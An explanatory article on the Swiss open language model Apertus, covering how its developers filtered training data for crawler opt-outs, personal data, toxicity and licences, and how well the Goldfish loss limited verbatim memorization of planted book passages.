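# Apertus: training data compliance, crawler opt-outs and memorization mitigation

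## What is Apertus, and what did its developers promise about its training data?

Apertus is a family of open language models from Switzerland. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano and released the first version on 2 September 2025. The name is Latin for "open". The developers wanted to train a large model on text whose origin anyone could check. They also wanted to leave out web pages whose owners had disallowed AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies), even if a page had been copied before its owner opted out.

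The first version came in two sizes, 8B and 70B, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The project's technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), puts the training text at 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it not in English. EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, says only "more than 1,000 languages". Both figures count the languages in the training text and don't measure how well the models handle each one.

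Most of the computing was publicly funded. CSCS provided over 10 million processor hours on its Alps supercomputer, the board that oversees the federal universities added funding, and the telecoms company Swisscom contributed as a partner. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project, which is part of the Swiss AI Initiative.

### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

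A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Apertus has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Its developers estimate that 4,096 tokens make about 3,000 words. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, or fewer in languages whose words split into more tokens.

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The model receives a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average penalty, or loss:

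$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given everything before it. The loss reaches zero only when that probability is 1 at every position, which means the model could recite the passage. No model reaches zero loss over trillions of tokens, and most of the improvement comes from learning grammar, facts and style. But the formula doesn't penalize recitation, and models do learn to recite some passages.

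A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with data on which answers people or other models prefer. The Apertus team post-trained its models on data in 149 languages and released both the pretrained models and the assistants, which have "Instruct" in their names. The promises about data mainly concern pretraining, because it uses nearly all of the training text, though the team also checked the licences of its post-training datasets.

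### Open weights and open data

Most models called open are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights") and anyone can download, run and adapt them. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* gives Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that developers of such models often disclose little about the training data beyond its size. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either the training data or exact instructions for rebuilding it. Swissinfo puts Apertus in this small group, along with the American model family OLMo.

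The Apertus release included the weights, the training code, the tests, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus*, links to scripts that reconstruct the training data from public datasets. According to Swisscom (2025), both models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The OSAI Index, an outside catalogue of the openness of AI models, lists well-documented code and weights from many stages of training.

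Publishing the filters and datasets lets outsiders check claims about what a model was trained on. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a developer used its articles. If the developer has published only the weights, the newspaper can't extract a list of websites from them. It can prompt the model and look for familiar sentences, but finding none proves little. With Apertus, the newspaper can run the published filters over the public datasets and see whether its pages remain. Outsiders can also find and demonstrate any mistakes in the filters.

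Rerunning the scripts shows what the published pipeline produces, but not that the released weights came from that text. Confirming that would require repeating the training, which used up to 4,096 graphics processors. The documentation can also be incomplete. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the official summary of training data for the later Apertus 1.5. It gave full marks to the account of public datasets but a C for transparency overall, largely because the developers had ticked a box stating that they used crawlers and then supplied no details.

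### How a refused page stays in the data

The Apertus team started from existing datasets for most of its text. Their largest source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived parts of the web for well over a decade and publishes each crawl as a separate snapshot. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, turned those snapshots into FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2, which covers the other languages. It removed the page code, identified the language, and discarded duplicates and junk. The documents keep their web addresses, so later users can remove everything from a given site.

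The Apertus web data spans 2013 to 2024. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that dataset builders who take crawler opt-outs into account at all typically apply only the rules in force when a page was crawled, which misses later objections. For example, the owner of a recipe site that Common Crawl copied in 2016 had no reason at the time to object to AI training, and could not have blocked GPTBot by name because OpenAI only announced it in August 2023. If the owner blocked GPTBot that autumn, the 2016 snapshot would still contain the recipes, and anyone who built a dataset from it would get them.

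Owners express these refusals in a file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on the site. Three lines are enough to block GPTBot:

```
# No crawling by OpenAI
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line is a comment for human readers, which crawlers skip. The second names the crawler the rule applies to. The third lists what that crawler may not fetch, and a slash alone covers the whole site. An owner who wanted to protect only an archive could put the archive's path there instead.

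The file works only when a crawler's operator has programmed it to read the file first and comply. A crawler whose operator ignores the file will receive the pages as usual, unless the owner also blocks it at the server. The rule above still allows every other crawler, including Common Crawl's CCBot. The file has no effect on copies made earlier or on copies of the same text on other sites. It also covers only the fetching of pages, not what anyone may do with them afterward.

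So a developer who wants to respect the owner's wishes has to interpret them. The Apertus team treated a block on one of the common AI crawlers as an objection to all AI training, including their own, and applied it to earlier copies as well. Neither reading follows from the literal text of the three lines, and both are generous to the owner. Applying the objection to earlier copies, known as retroactive filtering, is the project's biggest departure from usual practice.

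### Why verbatim memorization is a problem

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. A model that can continue a novel's third chapter exactly, given the opening sentence, has in effect kept a copy of that chapter, which goes beyond learning enough to summarise the novel. Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a model the start of a training passage and comparing its continuation with the original.

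Memorized text in a model's output may be an unauthorised copy, whatever the legal status of the training. For this reason, *Mimir* (2026), a report on a small model trained on permissible data, treats legitimate training and copyright as separate matters, and the model's developers audited memorization even though they had already vetted their sources. Memorization also raises a privacy concern, because a model may reveal a home address or a medical detail to anyone who happens on the right prompt. Taking down the original page does not prevent this, because it does not change the model's weights.

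Repetition makes memorization more likely. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, reviews experiments suggesting that a model needs to be trained on a passage a fair number of times before memorizing it, and that apparent cases of memorization after one exposure are often templates or common phrases. If that is right, the risk is greatest for text that many sites copy, such as song lyrics or much-quoted articles. Opt-outs also protect this text least, because a developer can remove the pages of a publisher that blocks AI crawlers, but copies on other sites stay in unless those sites opt out too. A project that honours opt-outs therefore has good reason to address memorization directly as well.

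### Four commitments

The Apertus developers made four commitments about their data. In the order in which they act, these are:

1. Choose permitted sources. The team used only openly available datasets, and took program code only under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions.
2. Honour opt-outs. The team collected the robots.txt files of the sites that contribute most text, as they stood in January 2025, and dropped blocked content from the whole 2013–2024 range.
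3. Filter content. The team replaced certain kinds of personal data, such as email addresses, with placeholders, and removed the documents that its classifiers scored as most toxic.
4. Limit memorization. During pretraining the team used the Goldfish loss, a version of the formula above that leaves out a small selection of tokens.

The word "permitted" in the first commitment can mislead, because for web text it means only that the page was openly accessible and the developers found no block on AI crawlers. Hugging Face's open licence for FineWeb-2 covers the collection, but most of the people who wrote the pages granted no licence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the corpus as "extensively filtered for copyrighted materials", yet none of the steps they describe checks an ordinary web page for copyright, which covers most web pages by default.

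The developers' claims about legal compliance varied in strength. At the launch, EPFL wrote that the team had given "due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. According to the technical report, the filtering was designed to produce models that comply with the Act's data provisions. The Swiss AI Initiative went further on the model card, where it wrote that Apertus uses "only fully compliant and open training data".

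### Since the launch

The project's report, *Apertus*, by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, appeared in peer-reviewed form in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. A new version, Apertus 1.5, came out the same month, and CSCS (2026) dates it to 24 July. The project's official data summary, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), gives 14 July as the day the model went on the EU market, and the project's website now lists its article on the release under 14 October. The CSCS date is probably the one to use for the public release, since it comes from a joint statement published that day.

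The developers made Apertus 1.5 by training the first version further, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. It accepts images and audio as well as text. According to Swissinfo, people had downloaded Apertus models more than four million times by September 2026. Swissinfo also found that the original 70B model was well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

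*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report for the new version, describes a model that keeps the opt-out filter and the Goldfish loss. Opt-outs were harder to honour for images because some image datasets record only the server that hosts a picture, or just the name of another dataset. The team notes that it could not filter those datasets by site, since there is no way to tell whose robots.txt to consult. The Swiss National AI Institute gives April 2026 as the cutoff for the pretraining data but still relies on robots.txt files from January 2025. If a site first blocked AI crawlers in mid-2025, older copies of its pages could still be in the training data.

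The project's wording has become more careful over the same period. The model card for the new version, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, qualifies the promise on opt-outs with "where possible". The abstract of the ACL paper by Hernández-Cano and colleagues uses "data responsibility" where the 2025 abstract had "data compliance". In June 2026 the project's home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, still advertised a model "Compliant at Scale" and "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the new home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, had the heading "Responsible at Scale", and the text beneath it no longer mentioned the Act.

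## What was removed before training, and what did that cost?

Honouring opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest from Apertus's training data. In tests on much smaller models, this made no clear difference to general knowledge but reduced medical knowledge. The Apertus team did not train a full-size model on the unfiltered data for comparison, so the effect at that size is unknown.

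### How the opt-out filter worked

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked web domains by how much text each one contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, then took the top million English domains and the top million non-English ones. Because some domains were on both lists and some sites had gone offline, they collected fewer than two million robots.txt files, all as of January 2025. If a file blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, or used "*" to block every crawler, they deleted the blocked content from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024. They kept the text of sites that had no available file.

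Suppose an Austrian gardening magazine has been in Common Crawl since 2014, blocked GPTBot in May 2024, and publishes enough to rank among the top million non-English sites. In January 2025 the team fetches its robots.txt, finds the block and deletes ten years of articles, most of them older than GPTBot. Because the team checked only one date, the articles would have stayed in the training data if the magazine had blocked GPTBot in February 2025 instead, or if it had lifted the block in December 2024 after a licensing deal with OpenAI. They would also have stayed in if the magazine had been too small for the ranking, or if its robots.txt had been unavailable.

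It is less clear what happened to sites that block only some of their pages. In the main text of their report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they removed any "contents blocked" by the file, which suggests individual pages. In the appendix, they write that they removed a website's content if it had blocked at least one crawler, which suggests whole sites. The Swiss AI Initiative's released tools fit either reading, since they include both lists of blocked domains and a checker for single web addresses.

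The filter removed about 8% of the English text, so it seems more likely to have deleted individual pages than whole sites, at least where a site blocked crawlers from only some of its pages. Many ordinary sites tell all crawlers to stay out of an administration folder, and if one such line had been enough to delete a whole site, the loss would have been far larger. The English list in Swiss AI's *robots-txt* collection also has about 488,000 entries, nearly half the number of English domains the team set out to check. Deleting half of the largest English sites should have removed much more text too, though the list may be long partly because it counts subdomains separately.

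### How much text it removed

FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, shrank from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens. FineWeb-2 shrank from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. The ACL version of the report also gives losses by document for other sources. DCLM-Edu, another English educational collection, lost 10.2% of its documents, and MegaMath-Web, a collection of math web pages, lost 13.5%. The team discarded far more text for other reasons. In the FineWeb-2 pipeline shown in the ACL version, only 8.3% of documents reached the final dataset, and quality selection and random sampling account for nearly all of the loss.

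Site owners blocked GPTBot more than any other crawler. Sites that blocked it account for 82% of the removed English documents and 75% of those in other languages. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, ranks second in English at 64%, so roughly a third of the removed English documents came from sites that blocked an AI company's crawler but still allowed Common Crawl's.

The counts behind these percentages can't be totals, though. The English table lists 2.2 million removed documents containing 6.7 billion characters, or perhaps 1.7 billion tokens, while the loss from FineWeb-Edu alone was about 400 billion tokens. The multilingual table is off by a factor of several thousand. The ACL version reprints both tables without explaining the mismatch. One guess is that the team counted only a sample of the data, in which case the percentages are still usable.

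### What the filter missed

The team checked only the top million sites in each ranking and counted text from all other sites as usable. The non-English ranking pools all languages, so sites in Estonian or Swahili were ranked against sites in Russian and German. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the multilingual losses fell mainly on the large European languages. Publishers in those languages may well block crawlers more often, but the ranking alone would also skew the losses toward those languages. The filter also missed any site that blocked only a crawler outside the list of eleven, such as Amazon's Amazonbot.

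Apertus 1.5 still relies on the January 2025 robots.txt files, so opt-outs made since then are a growing problem. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it crawls, so a site that later blocked its crawler, CCBot, kept its newer pages out of the archive, but a site that blocked only GPTBot did not.

Filtering out sites that block AI crawlers can leave copies of their text on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), all seven of whom also worked on Apertus, looked for such copies in FineWeb-Edu. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a page from nytimes.com. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, a fall of only about a quarter. The researchers read through the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles. Matches don't always mean that refused text survived. For example, those for the science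 news site medicalxpress.com were text that the site had itself republished from elsewhere. But for a newspaper whose articles circulate widely, blocking AI crawlers removed much less of its text than the owner might expect.

### Did honouring opt-outs make the models worse?

Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained with the refused pages and one trained without them. To measure it, they trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. One used the original FineWeb-Edu, and the other used a version filtered to honour opt-outs. Everything else was the same.

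On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, it trails by 0.3 points. Differences of this size mean little with only one training run for each model. Some of the tests were also too hard for models this small. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, both models scored about 20%, the same as guessing, so that test could not have revealed a gap. The results show no visible gap in small models, but they don't rule one out.

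In other tests, however, the filtered model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false statements written to trick a model.

To test specific subjects, Fan and colleagues used a method that needed less compute. They took a model already trained on filtered text and finished its training either with filtered text alone or with some of the refused pages added back. Adding back news or science pages had no consistent effect. Adding back medical pages helped in the longer of two runs, which totalled 1.7 trillion tokens. The score on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from biomedical research, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of public health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter run, of 100 billion tokens, the PubMedQA score fell slightly and the claims score barely rose.

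The medical gap appeared only with more training, which is a reason for caution about Apertus. Apertus trained on about nine times as many tokens as the longer run and has up to 47 times as many parameters. A larger model can learn more specialised detail, so excluding specialist publishers may harm it more. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

The researchers also tested what would happen if all news publishers opted out. They removed 1,158 publishers' sites from the filtered data, which cut another 4% of the tokens, and the average score on the ten tests was 42.6%. Even scores on questions about recent events and politics did not drop. The researchers attributed this to republished articles and to other sites that report the same facts. If so, honouring opt-outs has little effect on scores partly because the filter leaves so many copies behind, and a filter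 that also removed the copies might lower scores more.

### Personal data

The personal data filter searched the text for patterns that match email addresses, IP addresses (which identify a device on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers), and replaced each match with a placeholder. It did not look for names, phone numbers, postal addresses, dates of birth or medical details. A line such as "Maria Keller, Lindenweg 4, born 12 March 1961, maria.keller@example.ch" would lose only the email address.

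Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe this use of pattern matching as best-effort practice for hundreds of terabytes of text. Pattern matching is fast and works well for data with a rigid format. Names don't have one, and a filter that removed every name would also remove Napoleon and Marie Curie. Leaving phone numbers and street addresses unfiltered is harder to justify, since many of them follow recognisable formats.

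The team left code and mathematics unfiltered because the patterns produced too many false matches there. For example, a software version number such as 10.2.0.1 looks exactly like an IP address. Any real email addresses in those sources therefore stayed in, and programmers often put theirs at the top of a file. Apertus 1.5 uses the same filter.

### Toxic text

To find toxic text, the team trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The training examples came mainly from a public collection in which each text is scored for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and for violence and abuse. The team labelled a text as toxic if it scored above zero on any of these. Few texts were toxic, so the team discarded harmless ones until the two groups were equal in size.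 XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual model, converted each text into a list of numbers representing its content, and a small neural network learned to predict the label from those numbers.

The team scored the web documents with these classifiers and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language. A fixed percentage is practical because a classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts tends to overestimate toxicity on the real web, where most text is harmless. Its scores are therefore more reliable for ranking documents than for estimating how many are toxic. The drawback is that the filter removes 5% regardless of how much is actually toxic. If 20,000 of a language's million documents are toxic, the filter removes 50,000, including at least 30,000 harmless ones. If 80,000 are toxic, it leaves at least 30,000 of them in the data.

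The exemptions from toxicity filtering matter more than the threshold. The team did not apply the toxicity classifiers to code, mathematics, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu because it considered them already filtered by their narrow subject or by selection for educational value. FineWeb-Edu supplied all the general English web text in the first of the five pretraining stages, and DCLM-Edu supplied all of it in the last two. For the 70B model, those three stages cover about 8 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Educational pages are probably less toxic than average, but they were selected for educational value rather than low toxicity.

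Coverage of other languages is also partial. According to the language counts in the ACL version, the eight non-English languages with a classifier make up about 53% of the documents in FineWeb-2. Russian, the largest language in the collection, had no classifier, and neither did Japanese or Arabic.

### Licences in the post-training data

The team was much stricter about post-training data. They could use a web page for pretraining if they found no block, but a post-training dataset needed an explicit licence that allows redistribution and commercial use, such as Apache 2.0. They excluded datasets with unclear licences, bans on commercial use, or share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result under the same licence. The share-alike rule excluded material from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Where a dataset combined several others, they checked the licence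 of each part.

To measure the effect of the filtering, the Apertus team took a partly trained 8B model and post-trained it on three versions of Tulu 3, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. The first version was the original. For the second, they removed examples that overlapped with the test questions, a step known as decontamination. For the third, they also applied the licence filter.

The licence filter lowered the average score from 0.466 to 0.435, according to the corrected figures in the ACL version. That is a drop of 6.7%, although its text still gives 7.1%. The 2025 report by Hernández-Cano and colleagues mistakenly gave the averages as 0.443 and 0.417, which match the column for BBQ, a test of social bias. The table gives the corrected averages, along with the average without MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that the team scored in two ways.

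| Average score | Original | Decontaminated | Decontaminated and licence-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 scores | 0.470 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| The 11 scores without MMLU | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.456 |
| Six multilingual scores | 0.476 | 0.474 | 0.456 |

On the English tests, the whole loss comes from MMLU. The score fell by half under the stricter scoring method, from 0.513 to 0.253, and from 0.538 to 0.391 under the other. Post-training uses little data compared with pretraining, so changing that data doesn't usually remove half of a model's knowledge. It is more likely that the excluded datasets had trained the model to format exam answers, and that the strict scoring rejected answers in the wrong format. Mathematics and programming scores rose slightly after filtering. The multilingual loss is smaller but harder to attribute to formatting, since it includes a fall from 0.717 to 0.678 on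 a test of cultural knowledge.

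## Did the Goldfish loss stop Apertus from memorizing its training text?

In its developers' tests, Apertus reproduced almost none of the book passages they had inserted into its training data, even those inserted 128 times. The exceptions were famous texts such as the Bible, which exist on the web in many slightly different copies. Comparisons on smaller models suggest that the Goldfish loss is a major reason for the low memorization, but the team did not train a 70B model without it, so its effect at that size is unknown.

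### How the Goldfish loss works

The ordinary loss averages a penalty over every token in a passage, so a model can always lower it further by learning to recite. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

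As in the ordinary loss, $P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The only new part is the mask $G$, which is 1 at each position where the token counts toward the loss and 0 elsewhere. $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count.

The model still reads a hidden token when it predicts the ones after it, but it isn't trained to produce that token at that point. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to predict the token from its general knowledge of the language. A wrong word changes the text it is continuing, so the output often stops matching the original. Hans and colleagues trained two models on the first Harry Potter novel and prompted them with most of its opening sentence. The model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced the original text into the next sentence, while the one trained with the Goldfish loss got one more word right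 and then generated a different story.

Reducing memorization during training makes particular sense for a model that anyone can download. A company that runs a closed model can filter out recited text before it reaches the user, but anyone who runs Apertus can remove such a filter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also cite experiments in which a little extra training undid the safeguards of GPT-4 and Llama 2 and drew out thousands of training examples.

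### Choosing which tokens to hide

The Apertus team hid about one token in 50, or roughly 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. The method has three steps:

1. Before training, fill a table with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. At each position in the text, take the window of 50 tokens that ends there, multiply their ID numbers together, and convert the product into a row number in the table. This kind of conversion is known as a hash.
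3. Hide the token if the number in that row is below 1/50.

The same 50 tokens always lead to the same row, so the method hides the same tokens in identical copies of a passage. It never hides the first 49 tokens of a training sequence because they don't have a full window.

The three steps above come from the algorithm in the appendix, but the report's main text describes a mask "randomly sampled for each batch", and the ACL version repeats the phrase. The main text is probably loosely worded, because the team's account of where the method failed also depends on a fixed mask.

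Hans and colleagues tested both fixed masks and random masks that change with each batch, and found the random ones only slightly worse. Probability alone predicts a larger difference, because a changing mask would give little protection. The chance of hiding a given token on both of two exposures would be 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500, so a model that saw a 500-token passage twice would most likely have trained on every token in it. With a fixed mask, the same tokens stay hidden even after 128 exposures.

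### What nine hidden tokens can do

In a 500-token passage at the start of a sequence, 451 positions have a full window, so the mask hides about nine tokens. If a model has memorized all the other tokens and has a 95% chance of getting each hidden one right, it will recite the whole passage 63% of the time ($0.95^9$). At 80% per token the figure is 13%, and at 50% it is 0.2%. In real text, the chance varies widely from token to token. Almost any model can supply "York" after "New", but a surname that appears for the first time is nearly impossible to guess, and one such token is enough to prevent an exact copy.

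Preventing an exact copy is not enough, however, because a model that got all nine tokens wrong but returned to the original wording each time would still reproduce 98% of the passage. The method therefore works well only if a wrong token makes the model's later output diverge from the original, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Hans and colleagues mainly used much stronger settings. They hid one token in four, chosen with a 13-token window. That would hide about 122 tokens in the same passage. Even if the model had a 95% chance of getting each hidden token right, its chance of copying the passage exactly would be about 0.2%. They planted 2,000 Wikipedia passages 50 times each in the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and its recall afterwards was close to that of a model that had never seen them. Hiding fewer tokens protected less against memorization. With the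 stronger setting, the model learns from only three quarters of its tokens, so it needs about a third more text to reach the same prediction accuracy.

The milder Apertus settings come from a calibration that core team member Xu (2025) describes in a master's thesis, *Quantifying Training Data Retention in Large Language Models*. The longer window also helps because, with a very short one, the mask could hide the last word of a common phrase or an organisation's name wherever it appears, and the model might never learn it.

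### The test with planted books

The team tested Apertus using books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, as stand-ins for copyrighted ones. They planted passages in the training data between 1 and 128 times each and left others unplanted for comparison. After training, they prompted the models with the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original text.

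The score, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in both the output and the original in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated books score about 0.18 because common words such as "the" and "and" line up by chance. The table gives averages for the 70B model with 500-token prompts. "Variety" is the number of different tokens in the output divided by the total.

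| Times planted | Rouge-L, greedy | Rouge-L, nucleus | Variety, greedy | Variety, nucleus | Variety, original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.229 | 0.500 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.220 | 0.496 | 0.535 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 0.230 | 0.500 | 0.538 |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 0.246 | 0.499 | 0.536 |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.313 | 0.504 | 0.540 |

In greedy generation, the model always outputs the most probable next token. The greedy score was 0.010 higher for text planted 128 times than for text never planted, or five more matching tokens out of 500. The longest unbroken match grew from about five tokens to six or seven. Prompt length made little difference. Across prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens, the highest average in the ACL version is 0.194 for the 70B model and 0.188 for the 8B.

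The greedy results were hard to interpret on their own because Apertus often fell into loops and repeated the same themes. At most exposure levels, its greedy output had less than half the variety of the original text. A looping model gets a low Rouge-L score whether or not it has memorized the passage, so the team repeated the test with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%. Variety rose to nearly the level of real text and Rouge-L did not change, so looping was not the reason Apertus showed little recitation.

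Someone determined to extract text would use a stronger method than greedy generation or nucleus sampling, the only two for which Hernández-Cano and colleagues report results. Hans and colleagues tried a search that followed 30 candidate continuations at once and kept the most probable. A model with one token in three hidden resisted it, but with fewer hidden tokens the search recovered noticeably more text than greedy generation did. Apertus had far fewer than one token in three hidden.

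The exposure counts may also be too high for some passages. The team planted one set in the first 9 trillion tokens of the 70B model's training and a smaller set between 9 and 12 trillion. They prepared about 9.3 trillion tokens of data for that later stage, but the model trained on only about 3.4 trillion of them. If it saw the planted passages at the same rate as the rest of the data, it saw a passage planted 128 times in that stage only about 46 times. The same calculation gives roughly the full 128 for the earlier set. This could help explain why, among the most strongly memorized passages, recall was higher for the earlier set, although models usually retain recent text better. The team suggests that the texts in the two sets may differ in complexity.

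### Smaller models with and without the Goldfish loss

The best evidence that the Goldfish loss itself reduces memorization comes from *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors all worked on Apertus too. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, each size once with the ordinary loss and once with the Goldfish loss, with the settings later used for Apertus. The training data was 83 billion tokens, of which 2% were Gutenberg passages and the rest educational web pages.

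The Goldfish loss greatly weakened memorization in the models tested but did not eliminate it. With the ordinary loss, the 8B model scored above 0.95 on most of the passages it had seen 128 times. Given only the first 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 passages. With the Goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4. However, 0.4 is still well above the 0.18 for unrelated text, and the 8B model's scores still rose slightly on the passages it had seen most often.

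Training with the Goldfish loss, which hid 2% of the tokens, did not clearly reduce the models' ability in this comparison. The 8B Goldfish model did slightly better on most tests, for example scoring 76.9% against 76.0% on a set of easy science questions. At 3B, the Goldfish model did worse on the same questions, scoring 71.8% against 73.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Goldfish loss may improve larger models, but the differences are small and each model was trained only once, so these results are weak evidence of an improvement.

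### The missing 70B comparison

The planted-book test doesn't need a control to measure how much Apertus recites. But it can't show how much Apertus would have recited with the ordinary loss, because that would require training a second 70B model with that loss, on the same data and with otherwise the same recipe.

There are reasons to expect a 70B model trained without the Goldfish loss to memorize a lot. In the ordinary models of Xu and colleagues, substantial recall began at about 64 exposures for the 1B model, 32 for the 3B and 16 for the 8B. They extrapolate that a 70B model might need only two or three. Continuing their trend gives a number closer to four, but neither estimate is precise because the trend has only three data points. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues used models from the Llama 3 70B family to reconstruct nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from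 its first 500 tokens. Popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them, so *Alice* may have appeared far more than 128 times.

But Apertus-70B differed from the small test models in other ways that could have reduced memorization. Its peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step can change the model, was about one-twentieth of the 8B test model's. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they set it too low. Apertus-70B also trained on about 2.8 trillion more tokens after the last stage with planted passages, which gave it time to forget them. The Goldfish loss probably prevented most of the memorization, given how strongly the 8B test model memorized without it, but the low learning rate and the long delay may have helped.

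### Copies that differ slightly

The fixed mask protects a passage only if every copy has the same tokens. Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from canonical works, including the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. These works appeared widely in the web data before the team planted its own copies.

Suppose a Gutenberg edition breaks a line in the middle of a sentence and a web page prints the sentence unbroken. The line break is a token, so every 50-token window that contains it leads to a different row of the table. For those windows, the mask is in effect random instead of fixed. It hides different tokens in the two copies, and the model learns from each copy the tokens hidden in the other. Only about one token in 2,500 stays hidden in both.

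A single difference affects only the next 50 or so tokens, and then the windows match again. But Gutenberg books have a line break about every 21 tokens, so every window contains at least two. If a web copy has no line breaks, the two masks never line up. A 13-token window like the one Hans and colleagues used would fit between line breaks more than a third of the time, and in those cases the same tokens would stay hidden in both copies. Small differences in how the tokenizer splits words or treats spaces also make the masks differ.

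The explanation is convincing, but the team inferred it from the texts the model reproduced and did not test it by adding altered copies to the training data. Repetition may also have contributed, since the Bible probably appears there far more than 128 times.

Publishers' concern is that the opt-out filter left in many copies of newspaper articles from other sites, and these are the texts most likely to reappear with small changes. The Goldfish loss may still protect them better than poems and plays, because web articles usually have no fixed line breaks. A new headline or an inserted advertisement would disrupt the mask only for a short stretch of text, and the rest of the article would stay protected.

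### Where the prompt starts

Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary models recalled training text best when the prompt began at the very start of a training sequence, and that recall fell sharply when it began even 64 tokens later. Prompting from the start of each passage is therefore the strictest memorization test for an ordinary model, and the main Apertus results use such prompts. But among the 5% of passages that Apertus memorized most, recall did not decline steadily at later starting points, and the model recalled different passages from different points. Testing only from the start may therefore miss some memorized passages.

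The same study suggests another way to limit recitation, which is to put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text in front of each repeated passage. With this extra text, the 8B model trained with the ordinary loss had a Rouge-L score of 0.181 after 128 exposures, compared with 0.965 without it. Yet the model had clearly learned the passages, since its uncertainty about each next token fell from the equivalent of choosing among 82 equally likely options after one exposure to fewer than four after 128. A low Rouge-L score shows that a model did not recite a text when prompted in a particular way, but the model may still have learned a great deal of it.

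### Paraphrases, facts and personal details

The Goldfish loss targets word-for-word copying and leaves most other learning intact so that the model remains useful. Hans and colleagues measured how closely their models' continuations matched the original texts in meaning. The model trained with the Goldfish loss scored 75%, compared with 97% for ordinary training and 5% for a model that had never seen the texts. The Goldfish model reproduced none of the texts exactly, while the ordinary model reproduced 85% of them. A model trained with the Goldfish loss could therefore still closely paraphrase a chapter of a novel.

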